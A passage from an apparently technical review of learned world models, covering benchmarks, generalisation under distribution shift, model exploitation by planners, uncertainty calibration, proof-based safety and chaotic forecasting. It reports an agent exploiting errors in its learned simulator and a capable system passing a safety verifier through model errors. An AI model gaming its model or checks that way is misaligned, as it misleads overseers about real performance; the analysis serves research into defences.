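Humans scored 90.2%. Of the five language models in the main comparison, OpenAI's o3 did best with 27.5%. Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model that the researchers added later, scored 39.9% overall, with 55.8% for planning, 44.2% for masked frames and 19.8% for change detection. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores don't show how large the gap between humans and models is now.

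Warrier and colleagues collected 20 human attempts at each problem and used the 80th percentile as the human score, to exclude people who weren't trying. The models had a single attempt. Random guessing scores about 17% on masked frames. Claude's planning score is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that presses keys at random for up to 1,000 steps reaches the planning goal 40% of the time on average.

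More surprisingly, people also did better on all three tasks than a program that had the true rules of every environment, searched for plans and simulated what should happen. In change detection, for example, the program compared the old and new rules under random actions, which may take a long time to trigger the changed rule. A low score on AutumnBench can therefore mean either that an agent doesn't know the rules or that it knows them but uses them badly.

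The exploration records suggest that both problems affected the language models. People reset every environment at least once and often repeated the same actions afterwards, as in a controlled experiment. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 environments. On average, people triggered 92.5% of an environment's rules while exploring, compared with 69% to 83% for the five models. Models tended to score higher in environments where they had triggered more of the rules. But Warrier and colleagues also found cases where a model identified a contradiction between the test and what it had learned, but kept using the old rule.

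### A ladder of evidence

Yu and colleagues rank evidence on a scale from L0 to L7 that covers all these kinds of test, as well as tests of video quality.

| Level | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look real? | FID, FVD, human preference |
| L1 | Does it match a recorded future? | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and the scene? | ratings by vision-language models |
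| L3 | Is it physically plausible? | questions about physics, object permanence |
| L4 | Do different actions have the right effects? | action branching |
| L5 | Does it predict rewards and success? | reward accuracy, calibration |
| L6 | Does it rank policies as reality does? | Pearson correlation, MMRV |
| L7 | Does using it improve decisions? | success of plans and trained policies |

A model doesn't have to pass the levels in order. For example, a JEPA that produces no images can't be tested at L0 but may still plan well. Because L7 results depend on the whole pipeline, Yu and colleagues recommend reporting them with L4 to L6 results, which help explain why a model succeeded or failed.

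Their June 2026 survey lists about forty works that use world models to train or evaluate policies, produce training data, or generate plans for robots. L1 and L7 were the most common kinds of evidence, and many papers reported only those two. About a dozen compared rankings of policies (L6). Essentially none reported the gap between the return a model predicts for a policy optimised inside it and the return the policy actually earns. These counts are based on the measurements listed in the survey's tables, without a full audit of every paper. They show which evidence is missing but don't measure how many authors claim too much.

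If a benchmark must give a single score, Yu and colleagues suggest making it zero for any model that fails at L4, L5 or L6, so that attractive videos can't make up for the failure. As an example for tabletop robots, they would require a model to rank the effects of actions correctly at least 70% of the time and pairs of policies at least 75% of the time, and to predict chances of success to within about 15 percentage points of the observed rates on average.

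For teams that can't do all of this on real hardware, they propose at least a few action-branching tests, runs of three to five policies of clearly different skill in both the model and reality, and a check of whether the plans the model rates highest actually work.

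## Accuracy outside the training data

World models are most useful for questions that their training data don't answer, such as what happens when a robot pushes a cup fuller than any it has pushed before. Accuracy on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data is weak evidence of accuracy in such cases, which involve a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which it is used. Planning makes the problem worse, because a search for high predicted returns tends to end in unfamiliar situations where the model overestimates the returns.

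### Four kinds of shift

| Shift | Example | How to build the test set | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| New states | a cup fuller than any in the data | withhold a range of values, such as high speeds | error at each distance from the training range |
| New combinations | a full cup on a wet table, each familiar separately | withhold some pairings of familiar values | errors on familiar and new pairings, side by side |
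| Changed dynamics | someone has waxed the table | change a constant in the simulator, such as friction | success compared with a planner that knows the new rules |
| New policy | a planner pushes harder than people did | run policies unlike the recorded one | predicted return minus actual return |

When a model is tested on new states, an average over the whole test set can hide where the model stops working. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) also reports accuracy by distance from the training data. Its image generators placed objects correctly 100% of the time at trained positions and 97.4% of the time at positions between them. Far outside the trained range, the average was 29.7%, but accuracy fell from 49% at a distance of 4.6 pixels to 11% at 5.8 pixels. The generators produced still images, but researchers can also report a world model's errors by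 distance.

New combinations are harder to construct, because the tester has to show that each part is familiar. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) run three checks on each factor, such as an object's position or a movement's direction. All test values must lie within the training range. At least 95% must be no further from the training average than the 99th percentile of the training data, and at least 95% must fall where training data are not extremely sparse. They also measure the share of test combinations that lie in well-covered regions when all factors are considered together. A low share means that the test uses new combinations of familiar parts.

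When the dynamics of an environment change, success may fall because the model predicts the new dynamics wrongly or because the task itself has become harder, as when a block becomes too heavy to push. Comparing the result with that of a planner that uses the true new dynamics separates these causes. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for such tests, can vary mass and friction, as well as colours, lighting and textures, which change the camera image but not the dynamics. A fair test also has to give the model some recent history, because a change in friction can't be detected from a single image.

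Even when a model is given past observations, it may not have learned to infer from them a quantity that never varied in training. If gravity is the same in every training video, for example, a model can fit them all without estimating gravity. *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models* (2024) trained a video generator on objects falling under Earth's gravity and tested it with the gravity of the Moon and other planets. Without added constraints, the generator put the objects in the wrong places. The paper's method fixes this by forcing every generated frame to satisfy the correct equation of motion, but it works only because the researchers supply that equation.

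A new policy changes how often each situation comes up but not the environment's rules. Yu and colleagues recommend testing four groups of policies: those that produced the training data, a fixed set ranging from weak to strong, policies chosen to differ from the data, and policies optimised inside the model. For the last group, they recommend reporting the *exploitability gap*, which is the predicted return minus the actual return. Almost none of the papers in their survey reported it.

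### Simple mechanics inside and outside the range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of new states in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained video generators from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes of a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying sideways as it falls. The generator receives the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speeds, and produces the rest. A program then measures the speeds in the generated video.

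The largest model in the main comparison had 310 million parameters and was trained on three million videos. Its average error in the rolling ball's speed was 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were inside the training range. The correct videos, measured the same way, have an error of 0.010, so the model was nearly perfect there. Outside the range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. As a smaller model's training set grew from 30,000 to 300,000 to three million videos, that error went from 0.433 to 0.328 to 0.358.

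Follow-up experiments suggest why. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow balls (speeds from 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When the given frames showed a ball at a speed in between, the generated ball sped up or slowed down until its speed was close to one of the training ranges. When the gap between the ranges was narrower, the model generated most in-between speeds correctly. Similarly, for collisions, the model did well on missing combinations of speeds that were surrounded by training examples, and badly on combinations beyond the edge of the data.

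In another experiment, the training speeds ran from 2.5 to 4.0 and the test speeds from 1.0 to 2.5. When the training set also included mirror-image videos, with balls moving from right to left, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction after the given frames. The model seems to have continued with the most similar training video. Colour mattered most to the similarity. After training on balls of one colour and squares of another, a model shown a ball in the squares' colour turned it into a square. It kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 test cases.

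This is good evidence that these models copied similar cases instead of learning that undisturbed objects keep their speed. It is weaker evidence about today's large generators, which were trained on many more kinds of motion, so fewer cases may fall outside their training data. But scale has not obviously removed the problem. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation that again found failures on basic mechanics outside the training distribution.

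In their own experiments, they ran real and impossible videos backwards through three video generators to recover the activations that would have produced them, then trained linear probes on those activations to tell the two kinds of video apart. Accuracy was 81% for the best generator, 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2, and 50% (chance) for the compressed video that the generators take as input. So the generators compute something about physical plausibility, even though their own videos can be implausible. This doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues, because recognising an impossible event in a given video is easier than producing the right motion at an unfamiliar speed.

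### Familiar parts in new combinations

Kang and colleagues found more improvement with new combinations. They used a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, which allows 70 combinations. The training data left out ten of these, and people judged whether the generated videos broke physical laws.

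| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The variety and quantity of training data increased together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. Variety probably mattered more, because the model trained on six combinations already did well on those six. Model size also helped, since a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced implausible videos 24% of the time. Much of the progress did not show up in pixel scores. Between 30 and 60 combinations, PSNR on new combinations rose only from 27.1 to 27.3 dB, while the share of implausible videos nearly halved.

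*Apple-π* (2026), a benchmark for video models, found that scores were generally lower when several physical laws applied in sequence than when only one did. For example, a model may have to use the speed at which a ball lands as the starting point for the collision that follows. The models also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

AnyGoal tests combinations of positions and movements that arise when an agent gets a new goal. In the block-pushing task Push-T, an agent far from the block almost always moves towards it. A model trained on these recordings can predict well by assuming that the agent approaches the block, regardless of the action given as input. Nam and colleagues ask the agent to avoid the block instead. Each position and movement this requires is familiar on its own, but the data rarely show the agent moving away from the block.

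To test whether the models were using this shortcut, the researchers kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. Predictions changed less in states where the recorded agents had nearly always done the same thing. A small change can be correct, since some actions make little difference, but the pattern appeared in all four environments.

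The benchmark has eight new tasks, four that involve only free movement and four that require contact with objects. Nam and colleagues first gave several predictors the true positions of everything, so that errors could not come from misreading the image. Planning then worked at least as well on the free-movement tasks as on the original ones. It got worse on the contact tasks in every case, and prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand. Whether an object moves on contact depends on the combination of the hand's position, the object's position and the hand's direction, so a model can't predict the result by adding up the separate effects of familiar positions and directions.

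Planning with image-based models got worse on a task that only required a new route between two rooms, even though the models' predictions were more accurate than on the original task. Predictors given the true positions did not have this problem, so the likely cause is the learned representation, in which distances may be a poor guide to how close the agent is to its goal.

A realistic scene has too many combinations of factors to cover with data. Ten factors with ten values each have ten billion combinations. But if the next value of each factor depends on only three others, there are only 10 × 10³ = 10,000 local cases to cover. A cup's motion, for example, depends on the hand and the table, but hardly at all on the toaster. Nam and colleagues prove that a model that has correctly learned such local rules can handle new combinations without extrapolating. However, a model may not learn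 the rules correctly. In Kang and colleagues' table, two thirds of the videos of new combinations were implausible, even though the six training combinations included every pair of object types.

### Differences between architectures

Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *SmallWorlds*, examined whether network design matters. They trained four designs on the same randomly collected episodes, using the complete state of each environment rather than images. Each model received ten true steps and predicted the next 90 from the given actions. The table shows mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a column.

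| Design | Steady rotation | Circular motion | Spinning top | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model from Dreamer | 0.084 | 0.823 | 342 | 1,095 |
| Transformer | 0.023 | 0.978 | 64 | 546 |
| Diffusion | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 2.3 | 333 |
| Neural ODE | 0.00000013 | 0.0012 | 0.63 | 2,684 |

A neural ODE predicts how fast the state is changing and adds up the changes over time, which is how the laws of mechanics work. It was by far the most precise design on these mechanical tasks but the worst on Pong, where the state can change abruptly. Its advantage also shrank on long rollouts, because its errors grew exponentially while the other designs' errors grew less. On the spinning top, errors eventually fell, probably because the top comes to rest and is then easy to predict.

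The benchmark lets testers set ranges for quantities such as initial speed, so it is suitable for testing models on new states, but Li and colleagues report no results with a shifted range. Their comparison shows which designs fit the rules well within familiar conditions. It is still unknown whether the neural ODE would remain as precise at speeds outside its training data.

### How a planner exploits its model

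*Model exploitation* is the tendency of a planner or policy to end up where the model is wrong in its favour. It needs no special cunning and follows from choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates:

1. The model learns from data that cover some situations well and others badly. Its errors are larger where data are thin, and can go in either direction.
2. The planner proposes many plans and asks the model for the return of each one.
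3. It picks the plan with the highest prediction. A prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the model overestimates it.
4. The environment pays the true return, and the overestimate disappears.

Suppose ten plans are all worth exactly 50, and the model's estimates are 47, 62, 39, 55, 51, 44, 66, 48, 36 and 52. The estimates average 50, so the model has no overall bias. But the planner chooses the seventh plan, whose estimate of 66 is 16 too high. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, the highest of ten estimates is on average 65.4. With 100 equally good plans it is 75.1, and with 1,000 it is 82.4. The more plans the planner compares, the more the model overestimates the chosen one, even though the model hasn't changed.

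When the plans are equally good, the only harm is the false expectation. The harm is greater when some plans are more familiar than others. Suppose there is an eleventh plan that is well covered by the data, is worth 60, and has a correct estimate of 60. The planner should choose it, but the chance that at least one of the ten unfamiliar plans has an estimate above 60 is 1 − 0.841¹⁰, or 82%. The planner will therefore usually pass over the best plan for a worse one that the data cover less well. Training a policy inside a model repeats this selection at every update, so the policy can drift steadily into regions that the data cover poorly.

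The best-known example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's shooting game, in which an agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. In early experiments, agents trained inside the learned model found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from ever firing. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. These movements have no such effect in the real game. The agent could find them easily because it had access to the model's hidden state, as if a player could read the game engine's memory.

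Ha and Schmidhuber countered this with a setting called temperature, written τ, which controls how random the model's predictions are. They trained an agent at each of five temperatures and measured its average survival time over 100 games. An agent acting at random survives for 210 steps in the real game.

| Temperature τ | Score in the model | Score in the real game | Exploitability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
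| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | −174 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | −21 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents got nearly perfect scores in the model but did slightly worse than random in the real environment. Exploitation of the model is only part of the reason. At τ = 0.10, the monsters in the model never fire, whatever the agent does, because the prediction never switches from "no fireball" to "fireball". An agent trained there therefore doesn't learn to dodge. Higher temperatures bring back the fireballs and make tricks unreliable, since a policy can't depend on a precise sequence of events that may not recur. But too much randomness makes the game too hard to learn from.

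Choosing the best temperature required scores from the real game. A developer who looked only at scores in the model would have picked τ = 0.10, the worst of the five settings.

### Penalties for uncertainty

Most other defences try to estimate where the model is likely to be wrong. The usual method is an *ensemble*, a group of models trained on the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree where the data determine the answer and disagree elsewhere. Their disagreement is meant to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. If a firm push tips a cup one time in ten, more data will improve the estimate of that rate but won't make the result of the next push predictable. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that the two call for different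 responses. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to gather information or restrict what the system does, while aleatoric uncertainty calls for plans that work whichever outcome occurs.

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, use such estimates to make policies cautious when they learn from a fixed log. MOPO replaces each predicted reward r with

r̃ = r − λu,

where u is the model's estimated uncertainty at that step and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL compares the members of an ensemble in pairs. If two of them disagree by more than a threshold, it treats the situation as unknown and ends the rollout there with a very low reward.

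The argument for such a penalty starts from the same recursion as the simulation lemma. Let g(s, a) be the amount by which the model's wrong transition probabilities inflate the expected value of what comes next. If the rewards are known, then

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E[ Σ γ^(t+1) g(s_t, a_t) ],

where the average runs over rollouts in the model. If the penalty λu is at least γ|g| at every step, subtracting it removes all the inflation, and the penalised return can't exceed the true one. A policy with a high penalised return is then certain to do at least that well in reality. The guarantee depends entirely on u being large enough, which nobody can check directly because g depends on the true environment.

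In the example with eleven plans, subtracting one standard deviation (10 points) from each unfamiliar plan's score lowers the chance of choosing a worse one from 82% to 21%. If the ensemble's uncertainty estimate is half the true value, the penalty is 5 points and the chance falls to 50%. Raising λ can correct for this, but only if the estimate is too low by about the same factor everywhere. If the penalty is too strong, the planner will usually reject an unfamiliar plan even when it is much better.

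*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) cuts rollouts short when disagreement passes a fixed threshold, as Ni and colleagues' method does. As the model improves during training, disagreement should fall and the rollouts can get longer. All of these defences depend on disagreement being a good guide to error.

### Are the uncertainty estimates right?

An uncertainty estimate is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, 90% of a model's 90% intervals should contain the actual outcome. If a model gives a standard deviation σ for a bell-shaped error, about 68% of outcomes should lie within one σ of the prediction and about 95% within two. A model can rank its predictions perfectly by accuracy and still be badly calibrated, as when it predicts errors of 1, 2 and 3 cm and the real ones are 10, 20 and 30 cm.

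Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, found this combination in RWM-U, a published world model for a four-legged robot. RWM-U subtracts ensemble disagreement from the reward, as MOPO does. After 100 steps (two seconds), disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the errors, but only 4.6% of the true values lay within one σ of the prediction, instead of the 68% expected from a calibrated Gaussian.

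Singh traces the understatement to several causes. The five ensemble members share most of one network, so they can't disagree about anything the shared part gets wrong. At every step, the software also feeds all five members their average prediction, which pulls them back together, so their disagreement doesn't accumulate as the errors do. Letting each member continue from its own predictions raised coverage to 33%. Even for a single step, the errors were larger than the disagreement implied. Because the understatement changes with rollout length, no single value of λ can correct it. Rescaling the disagreement separately for each length restored the 68% figure but not the 95% one, so large errors were still more common than predicted.

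These measurements cover one robot, one way of walking and ten 20-second recordings, and Singh trained no policies, so they don't show how much the miscalibration would matter in practice. They are worrying mainly because the test was mild, using recordings from the same dataset that the developers released with the model and no deliberate shift. The truncation method above also uses five prediction heads on a shared network, but it trains each head on a different random sample of the data, which should make the heads more varied.

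Another possible weakness of an ensemble that predicts in a latent space is that its members can agree on a latent state that no longer corresponds to the robot's actual position. *Biased Dreams* (2026) tests for this by starting rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and comparing disagreement with the error in the robot's physical state. However, it uses ensemble disagreement to identify unfamiliar starting states, so it can't include unfamiliar states on which the ensemble wrongly agrees, which are the most dangerous for a planner.

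*Conformal prediction* avoids relying on the model's own opinion of itself. To get 90% intervals, a developer

1. sets aside, say, 500 recorded transitions that the model has not trained on,
2. measures the model's error on each of them,
3. sorts the errors and takes the 451st smallest, q,
4. and from then on predicts that the outcome will lie within q of the model's prediction.

The intervals cover at least 90% of new outcomes on average, however bad the model is, as long as the new transitions come from the same distribution as the 500. A new policy breaks that condition. Suppose 90% of the recorded pushes are gentle, and the intervals cover 95% of those but only 45% of the firm ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. If a new policy pushes firmly half the time, coverage falls to 70%.

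If the developer knows how often each policy takes each action, they can correct this by reweighting the recorded errors. The new policy makes firm pushes 50% of the time instead of 10%, so each recorded firm push counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each gentle one counts 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times. The developer then finds q from the weighted errors. In general, the weight is how often a situation arises under the new policy divided by how often it arises under the old one, multiplied by the same ratio for the action taken there.

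*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tested reweighting calibration data on a published world model and 192 transitions from a real robot arm. The calibration data were skewed towards small movements and the test data towards large ones. With the strongest shift, ordinary 90% intervals covered 55.0% of outcomes. Exact weights raised coverage to 91.0%, and weights estimated by a classifier trained to distinguish the two mixtures raised it to 90.9%. The weighting reduced the effective calibration sample from 500 transitions to 73. Capping the weights at five, a common way to limit this loss, lowered coverage to 83.8%.

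The test conditions were favourable, since both mixtures came from the same 192 transitions and differed in one known feature, which the classifier received as its input. No new policy ran on the robot. The method can't help with actions that are missing from the log, because there are no examples to reweight, or with changed dynamics, because the old errors then don't indicate the new ones. The 90% is an average over all predictions. A planner that picks the plan with the best predicted outcome may choose disproportionately from the 10% that the intervals miss, for the same reason that it picks overestimates.

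Hansen and Wang's warning signs, which don't use an ensemble, gave mixed results on entirely new tasks. The re-encoding error was high on these tasks, at 3.8, and fell to about 1 after further training on human play, as the rollouts became accurate. But when Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics on random actions, the error rose to 4.2 even though the rollouts had become slightly better. The re-encoding error seems useful for detecting unfamiliar scenes but less reliable for measuring small changes in accuracy.

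### Collecting data where the model is unsure

Uncertainty can also guide the collection of new data. For example, Hansen and Wang used an agent that looks 32 steps ahead for the actions with the largest re-encoding error, then chooses again after 16 steps. This agent seeks out the situations that MOPO would avoid because of its penalty on uncertainty.

The curious agent's recordings helped planning on new tasks almost as much as human play did. Recordings of expert policies worked as well as human play, and combining all the sources worked best, with a planning score of 0.390 compared with 0.362 for human play alone. Expert recordings cover the states that matter for the task and the curious agent's recordings cover a wider range, so it makes sense that a mixture helps.

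Rebalancing existing data can narrow some gaps. In Hansen and Wang's dataset, the 20 tasks with the most video supplied 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least supplied 0.7%. Sampling every task equally often during training improved rollout accuracy by an average of 0.9 dB and made predictions respond more strongly to actions.

Exploration has limits outside a simulator. An agent that seeks out high prediction error may get stuck on random events, like leaves moving in the wind, unless it can distinguish uncertainty caused by randomness from uncertainty caused by a lack of data. On a real robot, the least familiar action may also break something, so developers still need a way to rule out dangerous actions before the robot tries them.

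### Proofs relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes to rule out dangerous actions by proof. Its approach combines a world model that describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The paper argues that developers of AI systems above some level of risk or capability should have to provide such evidence, much as operators of critical infrastructure must already meet high safety standards.

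A proof of this kind applies to the model, and the model's errors limit how far it carries over to the real environment. If the model puts at most a share d of the probability in the wrong place at each step, the real chance of any event over H steps can differ from the model's by up to 1 − (1 − d)^H. For example, if a proof limits the chance of an accident in the model to one in a million over 1,000 steps, and d is 0.001, the real chance could still be as high as 63%. To guarantee a real chance of about one in a thousand, d would have to be about one in a million. A guarantee has to cover this worst case, although typical errors are much less harmful.

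Defenders can reply that the model only has to be cautious, not accurate. It could set an upper limit of 40 cm on how far a firm push moves the cup, instead of predicting where the cup will stop. A proof that the cup stays on the table then holds in reality as long as the true distance is always within that limit. This is a much weaker requirement than matching probabilities, and engineers routinely use such safety margins. But a very cautious model may allow no useful plan at all. The 40 cm limit is also a claim about the world, and it may be false on a waxed table. Only observation can support the limit, because a verifier can check only the reasoning that follows from it.

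Mittal and Gupta's work is a small example of this division. They used the proof checker Lean to verify part of the mathematics behind their coverage guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the robot still responds to a given action in a given state as it did before. Lean cannot check this assumption, which would be false if the gripper had worn down.

A capable system that searches through many plans for one the verifier accepts may find a plan that passes because of an error in the world model, a problem called model exploitation. Proof does not prevent this, because the plan is safe in the model. One answer is to check the model's assumptions while the system runs. *Towards Safe World Models* describes systems that look again, plan less far ahead or switch to a fallback when uncertainty exceeds the range that testers have validated. This helps if the system detects the error in time to prevent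 an accident and the fallback is safe, but not if the uncertainty estimate is as overconfident as the one Singh measured.

The best argument for the approach is probably that testing a system without a proof also relies on assumptions about the situations it will meet, and these often stay unstated. Developers who write a proof have to state their assumptions, which lets other people challenge them, and the proof rules out mistakes in the reasoning from those assumptions to the conclusion. This is most valuable where engineers can make the environment fit the model, for example by fencing off a robot's workspace and fixing its speed. Developers can prove much less about a system in an ordinary kitchen, where there are people and the floor is sometimes wet.

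## Chaotic systems

More data and better training can reduce most of the errors described so far, but some error is unavoidable in a chaotic system because the system magnifies small differences between states. Even a model with exactly the right rules will eventually make wrong predictions if it starts from a slightly wrong state.

### Attractors and the prediction horizon

An *attractor* is the set of states that a system settles into in the long run. It can be a single point, as when a sliding cup comes to rest, or a closed loop, as when a clock's pendulum repeats the same swing. On a *chaotic* attractor, the system stays within a bounded region but never returns to exactly the same state, and trajectories that start close together soon separate.

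The *Lyapunov exponent* λ measures how fast they separate. If δ(0) is a tiny initial difference between two states, then after a time t the difference is roughly

|δ(t)| ≈ e^(λt) · |δ(0)|.

At a stable resting point, every Lyapunov exponent λ is negative because small differences die out. On a stable closed loop, the largest λ is zero because a difference in timing neither grows nor shrinks. *Position* (Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a system as chaotic if it stays bounded and its largest λ is positive. The *Lyapunov time*, 1/λ for that largest exponent, is how long a small difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

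The standard example is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of rising warm air:

ẋ = 10(y − x), ẏ = x(28 − z) − y, ż = xy − (8/3)z.

A dot over a variable means its rate of change over time. The trajectory circles one of two lobes a few times, switches to the other, and keeps switching at irregular intervals. The largest Lyapunov exponent is about 0.906, so the Lyapunov time, which is its reciprocal, is about 1.1 time units.

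Solving the growth formula for time gives the *prediction horizon*, which is how long a forecast stays within a chosen tolerance:

T = ln(tolerance / initial error) / λ.

With an initial error of 0.001 and a tolerance of 1, T = ln(1,000)/0.906, or about 7.6 time units. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely only doubles this to about 15.2. A computer that solves the exact equations but rounds at the fifteenth decimal place exceeds the tolerance after about 38 time units. These are estimates, because λ is an average and errors grow faster in some parts of the attractor than in others.

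Random disturbances shorten the prediction horizon further, and measuring the starting state more accurately can't remove them. Durstewitz and colleagues ran the Lorenz system three times from the same state. With 1% noise the runs soon separated, and with 10% noise the researchers consider prediction beyond one Lyapunov time hopeless.

### Tracking and long-run statistics

A good model of a chaotic system follows the actual trajectory for a few Lyapunov times. After that, it should still visit the same states as often as the system does, and in similar patterns. Weather forecasters mainly need the accurate trajectory, while climate researchers mainly need the realistic long-term behavior.

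A model can have either one without the other. In *Formulation and Learning Of The Forecasting Problem* (2026), a learned forecast of the Lorenz system ended up on the wrong lobe, yet its states over a long rollout had almost the same distribution as the true ones. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports the opposite for a simulated food chain. Panda, a forecasting model pretrained on chaotic systems, was accurate for several cycles but not in the long run. (That paper is mainly about attractors that vanish as a parameter changes, a subject for the next section.)

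*Valid prediction time* measures tracking. It is the time until the forecast error passes a set threshold, usually expressed in Lyapunov times. For long-run statistics, researchers use several measures:

- *Distance between attractors.* The tester places a small bell curve on every state in a long true trajectory, does the same for the model's rollout, and estimates the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions. This ignores the order of the states, so shuffling a rollout wouldn't change its score.
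- *Power spectrum.* This shows how much of a variable's movement happens at each frequency, so it does depend on order.
- *Fractal dimension.* The tester counts the pairs of states that lie within a distance r of each other. If the count grows like r^d for small r, the dimension is d. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.05, slightly more than a flat sheet.
- *Lyapunov spectrum.* A system has one exponent for each of its dimensions. For Lorenz they are about 0.906, 0 and −14.57. Differences grow in one direction, persist along the trajectory, and shrink very fast in the third direction, which pulls the system back to its attractor.

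Two common failures look quite different from the true system on these measures:

| | True Lorenz system | Forecast that goes flat | Forecast that repeats a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power spectrum | broad | empty | narrow peaks |
| Fractal dimension | about 2.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest Lyapunov exponent | 0.906 | negative | 0 |

Forecasts flatten towards the mean because developers train and score them with squared error. Suppose a variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Long after the prediction horizon, a model that always predicts 0 has a mean squared error of 1. A model that produces perfectly realistic motion uncorrelated with the system's has an error of 2, because its own variance adds to that of the system. Squared error therefore favours the model that predicts the mean, which is the same averaging problem as with the cup at the table's edge.

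Another common score, the symmetric percentage error (sMAPE), reverses the ranking. It averages 200 · |x − x̂| / (|x| + |x̂|) over the forecast, where x is the true value and x̂ the predicted one. The flat forecast gets 200, the worst possible score, while the realistic one gets about 144 if the values follow a bell curve.

Durstewitz and colleagues tested models on records of electricity use, traffic, weather and brain activity. Over 10,000 steps, typical forecasting models either diverged or settled to a constant.

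The long-run measures need long rollouts, because a short one may cover only part of the attractor. Durstewitz and colleagues note that researchers usually simulate at least 1,000 steps, and often 10,000, and discard the beginning. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026) runs each model from 500 starting states for 50 Lyapunov times, discards the first five, and compares the remaining 450,000 states with the same number of true states.

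### Copying from the past

Time-series foundation models are large networks that developers train on many kinds of recorded data. Given a stretch of values from a new system, called the *context*, they continue it without further training, which is known as zero-shot forecasting. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, compared several of them with an algorithm that has no trained parameters:

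1. Take the last few values of the context.
2. Find the earlier stretch of the context that resembles them most.
3. Copy whatever came after that stretch, and repeat the copy if it runs out.

The test used 135 simulated chaotic systems with three to six variables. Each model received 512 points of context, or about 17 Lyapunov times, and predicted the next ten Lyapunov times. The pretrained models in the table have 200 to 500 million parameters. Higher values are better in the first and last columns.

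| Method | Valid prediction time (Lyapunov times) | Distance between attractors | Correlation with true fractal dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 2.15 | 0.122 | 0.80 |
| Chronos | 1.68 | 0.173 | 0.85 |
| TimesFM | 1.07 | 0.345 | 0.58 |
| Time-MoE | 0.92 | 0.354 | 0.52 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.79 | 0.346 | 0.52 |

Chronos came closest partly because it often copies too. Its training also rewards it for keeping the variety in the data, because it learns a probability for each possible range of values. TimesFM and Time-MoE learn by minimising squared error, and their forecasts drift towards the mean. Chronos did better than copying when the context was short, so it must also use other methods, such as continuing a local trend.

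Copying improves slowly with more context. On an attractor of dimension d, the distance to the best match shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the context, so halving the error takes 2^d times as much data. For the Lorenz system, this is about four times as much. By the horizon formula, halving the error extends the forecast by only ln 2, or about 0.7, Lyapunov times. On a ten-dimensional attractor, the same gain takes about 1,000 times as much data. Similar reasoning produced an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records would require 10³⁰ years of data.

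A copied forecast eventually repeats itself exactly, so it can't be chaotic. But if the repeated stretch is long enough, the measures above barely distinguish it from a chaotic one. Over rollouts of 316 Lyapunov times, the fractal dimensions from copying had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ones, compared with 0.12 for Chronos. Zhang and Gilpin warn that copying can produce misleadingly good scores in both the short and long term. They recommend testing abilities that copying can't imitate, such as inferring an unobserved parameter. The copying results weaken the case for long-run statistics as a criterion, since a model may match them by copying, although a mismatch still shows that the model is wrong.

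### Models trained on chaotic systems

Training on the model's own outputs, the remedy for drift described earlier, is harder when the environment is chaotic. The training signal passes back through every step of the rollout and grows by a factor of 2.7 for each Lyapunov time. After 20 Lyapunov times it is almost 500 million times larger, so training becomes unstable.

*True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) avoids this with sparse teacher forcing. During training, the model runs on its own predictions, but its state is reset at chosen intervals to one inferred from the data. The intervals are long enough for the model to learn from its errors and short enough to keep the training signal from growing out of control. The model, DynaMix, combines several small recurrent networks, has only about 10,000 parameters, and was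 trained on 34 simulated systems.

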